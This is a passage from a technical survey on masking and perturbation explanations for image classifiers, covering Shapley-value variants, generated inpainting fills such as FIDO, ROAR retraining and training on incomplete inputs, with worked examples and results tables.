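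Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither version is right in general. They criticize the phrase "relied on" in the objection's conclusion as ambiguous, because it can refer to either the inputs a particular model uses or the information that predicts the label.

Their example of the first kind is a bank's loan decision. An applicant who has no loan wants to know what to change, and the answer depends on the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from a lending website and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set up to ten features to their average values, in order of rank. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster, because the on-manifold ranking gave credit to features the model barely used.

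For the second kind, they simulated the response of leukaemia cells to a drug. The response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the goal was to find those 40. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. On-manifold values recovered more of the true genes by spreading credit across each group. But interventional values did about as well on a model that already spread its weights across correlated genes, and fitting that model took seconds instead of hours.

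Both experiments use linear models, so they clarify the purposes but don't test how a network behaves on unnatural inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interventional values can involve impossible data points, but they recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. They note that the two versions agree when features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, so the choice matters for image masks.

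*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions of Shapley values, because on-manifold values require an additional model of how the features are related and interventional values bring back the out-of-distribution problem.

### The influence of the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree with the objection's conclusion but think the usual argument for it is too weak. The usual argument is that nobody can tell whether a score fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because someone replaced the features and the prediction changed. If the same input had been familiar, the model would have been a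 different one, trained on different data.

They themselves argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data about which features are evidence for a class. On unfamiliar inputs, the prediction also depends on the model's tendencies before training and on the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of the training data. They call an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, when it conveys something other than what people expect.

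One example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a method replaces the word with a special mask token and compares the model's outputs for the word and the token. The token never appeared in training for this task, so the training data did not determine the model's output for it, yet every explanation the method gives depends on that output.

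The two-pixel data show how the seed can decide a mask. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ learns by gradient descent to output the value that the two pixels share. The pixels are always equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 1 but never changes the difference between them:

| Initial weights | Final weights | Pixel marked by the deletion mask |
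|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 |
| −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 2 |

The masks here use a fill of 0 and a penalty of 0.5 per deleted pixel. Each mask correctly identifies the larger weight, as Janzing and colleagues would want. But the data did not teach the first model to prefer pixel 1. A small training penalty on squared weights would pull both weights towards 0.5, so a routine training setting can also determine the weights.

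This argument depends on what the reader expects, since someone who expects a mask to show only where blurring lowers the score is not misled. The random seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues note, so the problem is a matter of degree. Their experiments are on text, and they leave the question of how the seed and the model's prior tendencies influence explanations to future work. They propose training on incomplete inputs but do not claim that this would remove these influences entirely.

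### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) strengthens the case against interventional values with a continuous version of the two-pixel example, where the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. One can give a function a chosen interventional explanation by changing its values away from this line, which leaves its predictions on the data unchanged. The explanation therefore provides no further information about how the function behaves on the data.

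Real networks are less free than this, because their architecture and training restrict what they do between and beyond the training images. The on-manifold version is not very informative in this example either. Each pixel determines the other, so this version splits the credit equally between them for every possible function.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also bases the choice on purpose. It recommends interventional values for debugging a model or discovering its mechanism, and conditional values for measuring what is predictive in the observed data. It adds that using interventional values this way implicitly assumes the features can vary independently. That is true of pixel values in a computer but not of the surfaces in a photographed scene.

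*DECAF* (You, 2026) instead tries to separate responses into evidence, contradiction and fragility. It takes two complete inputs that differ in one factor, such as the background, and gradually reveals both from the same uninformative image. At each stage, it compares the difference between their scores with the difference for the complete inputs. Differences in the same direction count as evidence, and differences in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete inputs get almost the same score, any difference along the way counts as fragility.

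Suppose that changing the background of a complete dog photograph changes the score by 0.01, but the same edit changes it by 0.3 when both images are half revealed. With a threshold of 0.05, the method would classify the 0.3 as fragility. In one comparison, changing only the way the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but barely changed the evidence.

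This supports the worry that partly hidden images can trigger large responses that are poor evidence of how the model responds to complete images. But You states that fragility alone cannot identify an off-distribution artifact, since uncertainty near a decision boundary can also cause fragility. The method also needs a trustworthy second image as a reference, and a photograph with a blurred region is itself unnatural.

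### What a blur mask shows under each position

If an explanation should describe the function the model computes, a deletion mask made with blur supports the claim that blurring this region with a given σ, while the rest stays sharp, makes the score collapse, and that the search found no smaller region with the same effect. This claim is true even if no camera could produce the image. It does not establish that the score would collapse under another fill, or that the classifier learned from its training data to depend on that region.

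If an explanation should use only inputs that the data could produce, the same mask is at most a reason to investigate further, because few photographs show a sharp dog with a blurred head. A preservation mask that blurs the background is better evidence by this standard, because the result looks more like an ordinary portrait. To deal with unusual combinations, Chang and colleagues instead ask which region would change the score most if plausible alternatives replaced it.

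Blur falls partly between the two positions. In the two-pixel example, blurring (1, 1) gives (1, 1) again, just as drawing a replacement from the data does, so a blur mask cannot distinguish A from B. In a photograph, blur restores whatever the neighbouring pixels determine, such as the colour of a clear sky. It does not restore an eye, even if the rest of the face makes it obvious that one belongs there.

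In Fong and Vedaldi's chocolate-sauce photograph, blurring the spoon lowers the classifier's score. This is good evidence that the classifier's output depends on those pixels, which is useful for debugging it. They also suggest that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce photographs contain many spoons, but that is a claim about the data, and checking it requires counting the spoons in those photographs.

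## Replacements generated from the visible pixels

A generated fill is new image content that a generative model produces to match the visible pixels. Photo editors use the same technique, called inpainting, to remove strangers from holiday pictures. In a mask search, it is meant to replace the score of one arbitrary edited image with an average over everything that could plausibly be in the hidden region:

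$$p(c \mid x_V) = \mathbb{E}_{x_H \sim p(x_H \mid x_V)}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x_V, x_H)\,\bigr]$$

Here $x_V$ is the visible pixels, $x_H$ is the hidden ones, and $p(c \mid x_V, x_H)$ is the classifier's probability of class $c$ on the completed image. Suppose a mask hides a dog's head, and half of the plausible heads given the rest of the photograph are beagle heads. If the classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.9 for images with a beagle's head and 0.1 for the others, the average is 0.5.

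The true distribution of the hidden content is unknown, so a generative model has to approximate it. Chang and colleagues built an average over possible hidden content into a mask search called FIDO, because it fills in the region that the mask drops out. They credit Zintgraf and colleagues with an earlier method that averaged over the contents of one patch at a time. FIDO can hide several separate regions at once, so it can also find regions that matter only in combination.

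### How FIDO searches for a mask

The 2017 method of Fong and Vedaldi adjusts a single mask. FIDO instead adjusts a probability $\theta(u)$ of keeping each pixel $u$, and draws its masks from these probabilities:

1. Set every $\theta(u)$ to 0.5. The probabilities form a grid of 56 by 56 values, which the method enlarges to 224 by 224.
2. Draw a batch of binary masks, keeping each pixel with probability $\theta(u)$ and hiding it otherwise.
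3. Give each mask and its visible pixels to the generative model, which fills the holes.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images and average the objective over the batch.
5. Adjust the probabilities by a gradient step and repeat, 300 times in all.

The final probabilities are the saliency map. One image takes about a minute on a single graphics card. Batches of fewer than 4 masks gave poor maps, which Chang and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients.

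With 1 for "keep", the deletion and preservation objectives are

$$L_{\text{del}} = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}\bigl[s_c(e) + \lambda\lVert 1-m\rVert_1\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{pres}} = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\theta}\bigl[-s_c(e) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the filled image. The paper prints the two size penalties the other way round, although its blending formula also uses 1 for "keep". Taken literally, its deletion objective would reward replacing the whole image, so this is almost certainly a slip in notation.

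The score $s_c$ is the log-odds, $\log p_c - \log(1-p_c)$. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is small, but it lowers the log-odds from 6.9 to 4.6. The search can therefore detect the effect of removing a small region even if the class probability stays close to 1.

A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so step 5 needs an approximation. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, who reuse FIDO with other fills, give it as

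$$\tilde m(u) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta(u)}{1-\theta(u)} + \log\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\right]\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each pixel. With FIDO's setting of $t = 0.1$, most values land close to 0 or 1. At $\theta = 0.5$, about 11% of them fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and at $\theta = 0.9$ about 4% do. If these softened values go straight into the blend, as they do in the version of Popescu and colleagues, a few half-blended pixels remain during the search.

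### Why a continuous mask does not fit a generator

A generator needs a mask that marks each pixel as either hidden or visible, but a mask value of 0.5 leaves half of the original pixel in the image. If the generator treats that pixel as visible, it copies content the mask was meant to remove. If it treats the pixel as hidden, it generates new content, which is then blended with a faded copy of the original.

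Chang and colleagues found that results were highly sensitive to the cutoff that decides which pixels count as hidden. They took the older continuous search and used a GAN to fill every pixel beyond the cutoff, testing cutoffs from 0 to 1 on 1,000 ImageNet images. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.) Depending on the cutoff, the masks were either far too spread out or far too small. Chang and colleagues scored the masks on two measures, where lower is better. Localization error is the share of images where a box around the mask fails to match a human-drawn box around the object, and the Saliency Metric is Dabkowski and Gal's crop score.

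| Search and fill | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous mask, blur | 61.3% | 1.097 |
| Continuous mask, random colours | 55.0% | 0.912 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, cutoff 0.3 | 79.1% | 0.535 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, cutoff 0.4 | 57.5% | 0.595 |
| Continuous mask, GAN, cutoff 0.5 | 63.1% | 1.103 |
| FIDO, blur | 48.7% | 0.763 |
| FIDO, random colours | 53.3% | 0.784 |
| FIDO, GAN | 52.1% | −0.092 |

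Moving the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly doubles the Saliency Metric. In the table, switching to FIDO improved both scores even when the fill was still blur or random colours, so some of the improvement over the 2017 method came from the search rather than from generated content. Adding the GAN to FIDO then greatly improved the Saliency Metric but did not clearly improve localization.

### Six fills in the same search

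For their main comparison, Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills on a ResNet, using the preservation objective and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Fill | Source of the replacement | Localization error | Saliency Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | Average of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | The photograph, blurred with σ = 10 | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random | Random colours with Gaussian noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
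| Local average | Visible pixels in a 15 by 15 window | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | Network trained to complete images | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | Network that reuses texture from elsewhere in the image | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The VAE, or variational autoencoder, encodes an image as a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Chang and colleagues used its average prediction because this worked better than random samples. That departs from the formula, which averages the classifier's scores over many complete images instead of scoring one averaged image. The GAN also departs from the formula if it always returns the same completion for a given mask, since the search then scores only one completion per mask.

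The GAN has the best Saliency Metric and the worst localization error. Small masks would explain both results. A localization counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is more than half of their combined area. A mask that marks just a bird's head fails this test, even if the head is all the classifier needs. The same mask can do well on the Saliency Metric, because the classifier can still give the bird a high probability from a small crop of the head.

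A fixed central rectangle that covers half of every image, chosen without consulting the classifier, has a localization error of 46.9% and a Saliency Metric of 0.414. Of the fills, only the local average beats it on localization, by 0.2 points, and only the GAN beats it on the Saliency Metric. The GAN also beats human-drawn boxes, which score 0.392 on that metric, so its masks pick out smaller or more recognizable regions than boxes around whole objects. This is fairly strong evidence that the masks are compact and informative, because the Saliency Metric crops the image and needs no fill.

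The artifacts also differed between fills. With mean colour, blur and random colours, FIDO's maps had more stray marks outside the object, which Chang and colleagues think may fool the edge filters in the classifier's early layers. In the older continuous search, blur tended to produce small isolated patches, and random colours produced odd lines away from the object. The GAN left the fewest artifacts, but some small ones remained without a smoothness penalty. All the methods they compared produced artifacts when the size penalty was low.

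To measure artifacts, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of each mask lay outside the human-drawn box, using 1,971 images. The GAN did best, but this measure also penalizes a method for correctly marking background that the classifier uses. In one of their own examples, the mask for a tench, a kind of fish, includes part of the net around it, and they suggest that the classifier uses the net.

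### A removal test with the same generator

Chang and colleagues also replaced pixels with the GAN's output in order of importance and counted how many replacements it took to lower the log-odds by a given share. On 1,533 correctly classified images, FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest replacements.

The same generator was used to optimize the masks and to test them, which favours masks that exploit how it fills regions. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that FIDO with the local average or the VAE also beat the simpler fills under the GAN test, so the advantage is not specific to one network. But all three fills copy or predict from the surrounding pixels, so they may fail in the same ways, and the test could miss evidence that all of them restore.

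### Adding an inpainter to older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, changed only the fill in three existing methods, replacing it with the output of DeepFill-v1, the GAN that FIDO also uses. The first method slides a grey square over the image and records how the score changes. The second, LIME, hides random combinations of irregular patches. The third is a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's optimized mask. They tested 2,000 correctly classified images each from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes.

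The optimized mask needed more work than the other two. Agarwal and Nguyen found that adding the inpainter to the original method did not make the masks more accurate, and they suspected that the size and smoothness penalties outweighed its effect. Their simplified version, MP2, has neither penalty and does not jitter the image. It starts from the intact photograph and at each step hides the two cells with the largest gradients on a 28-by-28 grid, stopping when the class probability falls to chance. MP2-G is the same method with inpainted content instead of blur.

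| ImageNet result (lower is better) | Original method | MP2, blur | MP2-G, inpainted | FIDO with GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization error | 29.35% | 24.40% | 24.03% | 27.9% |
| Deletion score | 0.1654 | 0.1530 | 0.1311 | 0.1638 |

Most of the improvement in localization came from the simplification. The inpainter reduced the error by a further 0.37 percentage points, about 7 images out of 2,000. But it accounts for almost two-thirds of the improvement in the deletion score, which is the area under the curve of the class probability as the most important pixels disappear. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, so the gain cannot come from using the same generator for the search and the test.

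Agarwal and Nguyen write that MP2-G had the best deletion score of all the methods, but their results show that LIME with inpainting did better. It scored 0.1171 on ImageNet and 0.1582 on Places365, compared with 0.1871 for MP2-G on Places365.

They also checked whether inpainting removes an object more completely than other fills. They replaced the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and tested a separate classifier, Inception-v3, on the results. It still identified the species correctly in 26.4% of the images with a blurred bird, 13.3% with a grey one, 8.9% with an inpainted one and 4.4% with noise. Noise lowered accuracy the most, but it also creates the least natural images, so the noise itself may have caused part of the drop. Blurring entire ImageNet photographs with σ = 10 left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32, which confirms that this common blur leaves a lot of evidence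 in place.

### Whether the maps change with the settings

A map is hard to trust if it changes with an arbitrary setting. Agarwal and Nguyen ran the optimized masks on grids of 28, 56 and 112 cells per side and compared the resulting maps for 1,000 ImageNet images. Inpainting raised the average rank correlation between maps from 0.52 to 0.70, but structural similarity barely changed, from 0.476 to 0.479. Inpainting also made LIME's maps more consistent between random samples. With 150 patches, their rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.38, which is still low. For the sliding square, rank correlation across patch sizes fell from 0.40 to 0.32, although the study's other two measures improved.

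The classifier's reaction to unnatural images explains part of this. With grey fills, it gave about a fifth of LIME's edited images one of three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly. A grey sliding square outside the box around the object still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted square.

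A stable map can still be inaccurate, though. A fill that always restored the original image would produce the same empty map with every setting. Inpainting also made LIME less consistent on some images, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. In one such image, Agarwal and Nguyen observed that the target class kept a high probability after inpainting, so LIME had little change in the score to use.

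### Which objective suits a generator

Chang and colleagues prefer preservation because deletion produced more artifacts. Agarwal and Nguyen, who tested both tasks on 50 bird photographs, prefer deletion because its results looked more realistic. DeepFill-v1 continued the background when they hid the bird, but when they hid the background, it pasted feathers and beaks into the surroundings because only the bird was visible.

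The pasted feathers add evidence that could help a preservation mask keep a high score while showing very little of the real bird. MP2-G gets better results than FIDO, but the two methods also search differently, so we cannot tell from these results which objective is better.

### When the generator restores the evidence

The standard example against generated fills is a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a generator would replace hidden snow with more snow, which leaves the evidence in the image, and would also replace the hidden dog with snow, which adds evidence. The paper raises this objection to using generated fills when testing finished saliency maps, but it applies equally when searching for a mask.

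Suppose a photograph is 70% snow and 30% husky, and a classifier's score is the share of the image covered by snow. The deletion penalty is 0.2 times the share of the image replaced. Replacing all the snow with grey lowers the score from 0.7 to 0 and adds a penalty of 0.14, so the best mask marks exactly the snow. If a generator always fills the replaced area with snow, no replacement can lower the score, so the best mask is empty.

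The preservation game fails differently, because the mask only has to keep enough of the photograph for the generator to infer snow. It may keep a patch of snow, which is at least the evidence the classifier uses. But if the generator has learned that huskies usually stand in snow, keeping part of the dog works just as well, and the mask then marks an animal that the classifier ignores.

A generated fill doesn't reveal the importance of regions the generator predicts correctly, just as a black fill doesn't reveal the importance of black objects. This can happen even when the generator restores a region only some of the time. Suppose losing a dog's eye lowers the score by 0.5, but the generator redraws the eye in 70% of its samples. The average drop is then only 0.15, so a penalty of 0.2 for covering the eye would keep it out of the deletion mask.

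An empty mask doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the classifier looks for snow. A defender of generated fills could still argue that it is the right answer to the question in the formula, since content that the generator can infer adds no information to the visible pixels.

Picard and colleagues support the objection with examples but do not measure how often the problem occurs. In one example, a diffusion model rebuilt almost the same image after two very different masks were applied, one of scattered pixels and one more structured, so both masks would get nearly the same deletion score. Chang and colleagues found related evidence when they removed random pixels from 1,000 images. The VAE and the GAN preserved the class probability much better than the simpler fills did. They treat this as a sign that the generated images are realistic, but a generator that can repair random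 gaps can also repair the gaps that a mask is meant to create.

Popescu and colleagues tried to reduce restoration by making the fill less like the original. They used knockoffs, which are replacement values that have the same statistical relationships as the real pixels but correlate with them as little as possible. On 2,966 handwritten digits, FIDO with knockoffs had a better (lower) average Saliency Metric than FIDO with a VAE, with scores of −0.391 and −0.334 for one common threshold. The advantage came mainly from the digits 0, 3 and 8, and the VAE did better on most of the others.

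Popescu and colleagues' VAE masks often marked only a few pixels at the ends or curves of a digit, whereas their knockoff masks marked whole strokes. They conclude that the VAE misses evidence. But they had no independent record of which pixels the classifier needs, so the extra strokes could also come from the knockoffs. A knockoff is often an image of a different digit, such as an 8 for a 3, which introduces evidence for another class. The mask then shows what would turn one digit into another, which is slightly different from what the classifier used to recognize the first.

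### When the generator makes mistakes

The generator's errors become part of every image the search scores. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far LIME's edited images were from real photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower for more similar sets of images. They compared 10,000 real images with five edited versions of each. The distance was 30.5 when each hidden patch was filled with its average colour, 56.5 with DeepFill, and 6.7 with LaMa, a newer inpainter.

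By this measure, DeepFill's results were less realistic than flat patches of colour. This weakens the assumption that a generated fill is automatically closer to the training distribution, at least for the scattered, irregular holes that LIME makes. FIDO's initial holes are even more scattered, because it starts by hiding about half of all pixels at random.

A low distance can also be a problem, because a generator that restored the original photograph exactly would do perfectly on this measure. LaMa came close to this when Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips. The hidden region left a few edge pixels visible, and LaMa rebuilt the fruit from them. Extending the region by 8 pixels in every direction removed these clues, and in their examples the class probability then fell sharply. This does not work for snow, which the generator can infer from anywhere else in the picture. Extending the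 region also makes the explanation less precise, because the score now depends on pixels just outside the region that the map marks.

Optimization may favor masks that exploit a generator's mistakes. The optimizer selects which pixels stay visible, and the generator fills in the rest from those pixels, so keeping a few well-placed feathers could lead it to generate a whole wing. Chang and colleagues accept that their method is limited by the quality of its generator.

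Repeating the test with a second generator would expose some of these errors. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) does this in a study of how models that describe images respond when an object is removed. The study first used a diffusion-based inpainter, then repeated the test on a new set of 1,306 scenes edited with a GAN. Its main finding, a gap between the models and people, persisted. The same check would show whether an optimized mask depends on the particular generator used, but two good generators would both fill the snow back in.

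### Diffusion fills from 2024 to 2026

Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, are now the usual choice for realistic inpainting, but no published method from 2024 to 2026 seems to use one to fill in masked regions during a search like FIDO's. The closest recent methods use diffusion to change an image's class, to edit a region chosen beforehand, or to test finished saliency maps.

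Computing time is one likely reason. FIDO needs at least 4 fills in each of its 300 rounds, or at least 1,200 per photograph. If a diffusion model took 5 seconds per fill, a single mask would take at least 100 minutes. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa over diffusion to save time, since LIME typically needs 1,000 edited images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* does use a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, to replace objects or backgrounds in drone images, but a segmentation model helps define the regions.

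Large holes are another difficulty, especially for preservation masks, which often hide 80% or more of the image. According to *IS-Diff* (2025), common diffusion inpainting methods can produce content that clashes with the visible pixels and may fail when the hidden region is large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to test finished maps. It removes at most half of the image, because beyond that the model often adds another object. It also groups pixels into 16-by-16 patches, because the model handles isolated pixels poorly. Both limits would rule out the random masks FIDO starts with.

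Several methods avoid restoration by steering the fill towards a different class. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) allows changes only within a region chosen beforehand, by hand or from an existing saliency map. A diffusion-like model fills the region while the classifier's gradient pushes the content towards the new class. In one example, changing only a bird's head changes the label from "jay" to "bulbul".

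Steering makes the generator less likely to redraw the jay, but it does so by deliberately adding new evidence. The result shows that a bulbul's head in that place would change the label, but not that the classifier relied on the jay's head in the original photograph, because the new evidence may outweigh old evidence still visible elsewhere. The method can also start from a partly noised copy of the original region instead of an empty one, which makes the edits subtler but keeps some of the content that a deletion mask would need to remove.

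Other methods let the classifier influence the region as well:

- *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes an earlier method called ACE, which first finds pixel changes that alter the decision, keeps the largest of them as a binary mask, and then uses diffusion to make the result look natural.
- *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) combines an adversarial attack on the classifier with diffusion inside a binary mask.
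- *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to adapt its masks while the diffusion model is generating the image, which is the nearest of the three to a joint search for region and fill.

These masks mark where new content can produce a different label. Better diffusion models should reduce visible errors in all such methods, but greater realism does not prevent a generator from restoring the snow. More capable generators may even make this problem worse, as LaMa's rose hips suggest, because they can infer the hidden content from fewer visible pixels.

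A more direct remedy is to restrict what the generator can draw. *IBO* (2024), which uses inpainting to evaluate saliency maps for microscope images of tissue, relies on a diffusion model trained only on normal tissue. Because the training data contains no tumours, the model should not restore the evidence when it fills a tumour region, even if some of the tumour is still visible. This works because doctors know in advance what the absence of a tumour looks like. The equivalent for the husky would be a generator trained without snow, but people would think to build one only if they already suspected that the classifier relies on snow.

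## Models trained or modified to accept missing regions

A classifier that could accept an incomplete photograph would not need a realistic fill. The missing region could be left empty or marked with a plain grey patch, which the classifier would not treat as part of the scene.

Researchers have tried to make classifiers accept images with missing regions by retraining them on incomplete images, by changing how a trained network processes the missing regions, and by correcting its output afterwards. Larger changes make it less certain that a mask still explains the original classifier.

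### ROAR

The best-known retraining procedure is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to test explanation methods, not to produce explanations:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, using the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them with the average colour.
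3. Train five new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in the method's favour.

Retraining separates the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels are replaced. A ResNet-50 trained on images altered this way gets 63.53% of them right. So at most about 13 points of the drop were unavoidable for this architecture, and nearly all the rest came from the ordinary network never having seen such images.

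However, like the networks that Jain and colleagues retrained, the new network may use different evidence from the original. In the earlier two-pixel example, both pixels always match, and model A uses only pixel 1. A correct mask for A removes pixel 1 from every image. A new model then learns the label from pixel 2 and is still always right, so ROAR measures no drop in accuracy even though the mask is correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and test several levels of removal partly for this reason.

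Their own validation example has a subtler problem. They generate data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ is noise shared by all features, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise. Only four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry the signal. A ranking that puts the other twelve first should look bad, but without retraining, accuracy falls quickly when these twelve are removed. With retraining, it holds until the four informative features start to go. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining is misleading.

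But the original model does use the twelve features. For these data, the best linear weights are proportional to

$$a - d\,\frac{a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

which is generally not zero where $a$ is zero. The model uses the twelve features to subtract the shared noise, and without them its predictions get worse. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four that remain. So the test without retraining is right about the original model, and ROAR is right about which features the task needs.

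ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. They tested 18 methods, but not optimized masks. Kolek and colleagues measured 12 seconds per image for smooth masks. At that rate, making the masks alone for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 178 days on one machine.

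### ROAR's preference for smooth masks

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR to evaluate the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, on the small images of CIFAR-10 to limit the computation. These masks did slightly better than the paper's own method. The paper suggested that their smoothness may be the reason, and its method caught up once its maps were smoothed too.

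Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this is a general bias. They applied a slight Gaussian blur to finished saliency maps. The blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. Many of the gains were small.

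Two ways of removing pixels at random, neither of which looks at a classifier, show how much the shape of the removed area can matter. These are the accuracies of retrained networks on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Share removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but removing a rectangle can erase a whole object, such as a bird. Most optimized masks are smooth by design, so a good ROAR result is weak evidence that they show what the classifier uses. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the ROAR score.

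### Training on inputs with features removed

Hase and colleagues object that the random seed influences explanations based on unfamiliar inputs. ROAR trains new models to judge explanations of an old one, whereas Hase and colleagues train a model that they intend people to both use and explain. If people use the retrained model, a mask for it explains the right model. Whether the mask also explains the original matters only if the original stays in use.

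Counterfactual Training doubles each training batch by including every text twice, once intact and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Both versions have the same label. The method lowers accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. In a separate test on texts with random words removed, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing a word.

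Those differences were large for ordinary models. Using a special mask token and switching off attention to the missing words worked best. Filling the gaps with words from a language model, the closest equivalent to a generated image fill, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. A natural-looking replacement is therefore not necessarily the one a model handles best.

Hase and colleagues also tried an optimized mask on both kinds of model, so theirs is the most direct test of the combination. They adapted Fong and Vedaldi's search to text, sampling binary masks during the optimization, much as FIDO does, and hiding words by switching off attention to them. The table shows how many points the model's confidence fell when the search removed between 5% and 50% of the words, as in the deletion game. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the best.

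| Dataset | Optimized mask, ordinary model | Optimized mask, retrained model | Random search, ordinary model | Random search, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 53.2 | 49.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 30.0 | 17.7 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 31.7 | 18.1 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 19.3 | 11.4 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 20.2 | 11.4 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

Both searches cause smaller drops in the retrained models. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the drop in ordinary models comes from unfamiliar inputs, on which confidence is easier to push to an extreme. Another possible reason is that a model trained to classify texts from a twentieth of their words has learned to use whichever words remain, so it may actually depend less on any particular word.

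The optimized mask did worse than random search throughout, including in the preservation version of the test. This is evidence against the gradient search, not against retraining, and it may not apply to images. Each search was limited to about 1,000 passes through the model, which is enough to try a fair share of the possible masks for a short sentence but almost none of those for a photograph.

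In the two-pixel example, suppose we retrain a linear model without an offset on equal numbers of intact images and images with one pixel set to 0, keeping the original labels. The squared error is smallest when both weights are 0.6, so models A and B, and even the erratic model C, all end up with these weights if they train for long enough. With a fill of 0 and a penalty of 0.2 per pixel, the deletion mask now marks both pixels. The random seed no longer affects the mask, as Hase and colleagues want, but the mask also no longer shows that A originally used only pixel 1.

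### Training the classifier alongside the mask generator

A mask generator can be trained together with the classifier. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared this approach, adopted from Zolna and colleagues, with training the generator against one fixed ResNet-50. In the joint version, the classifier keeps learning from masked images while the method stores up to 30 of its past states. The generator is trained to find masks that work against states drawn from this pool. The generator's objective never changes the classifier's weights, so the classifier is not trained to make that objective easier to meet.

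Using a pool of classifier states makes it harder to exploit a quirk of one network, because a pattern that fools the current state may fail against an earlier one. With both objectives in use, the localization error on 50,000 held-out ImageNet images was 36.1% for the fixed classifier and 33.2% for the pool. Filling the masked regions with blur or with one of two inpainters did not lower the error for either. Phang and colleagues suggest that inpainting may help less when the classifier has already learned to handle masked images.

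However, Phang and colleagues stress that the two versions serve different purposes. A mask made for the fixed classifier should show what matters to that classifier, while one made against the pool should show every region that any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

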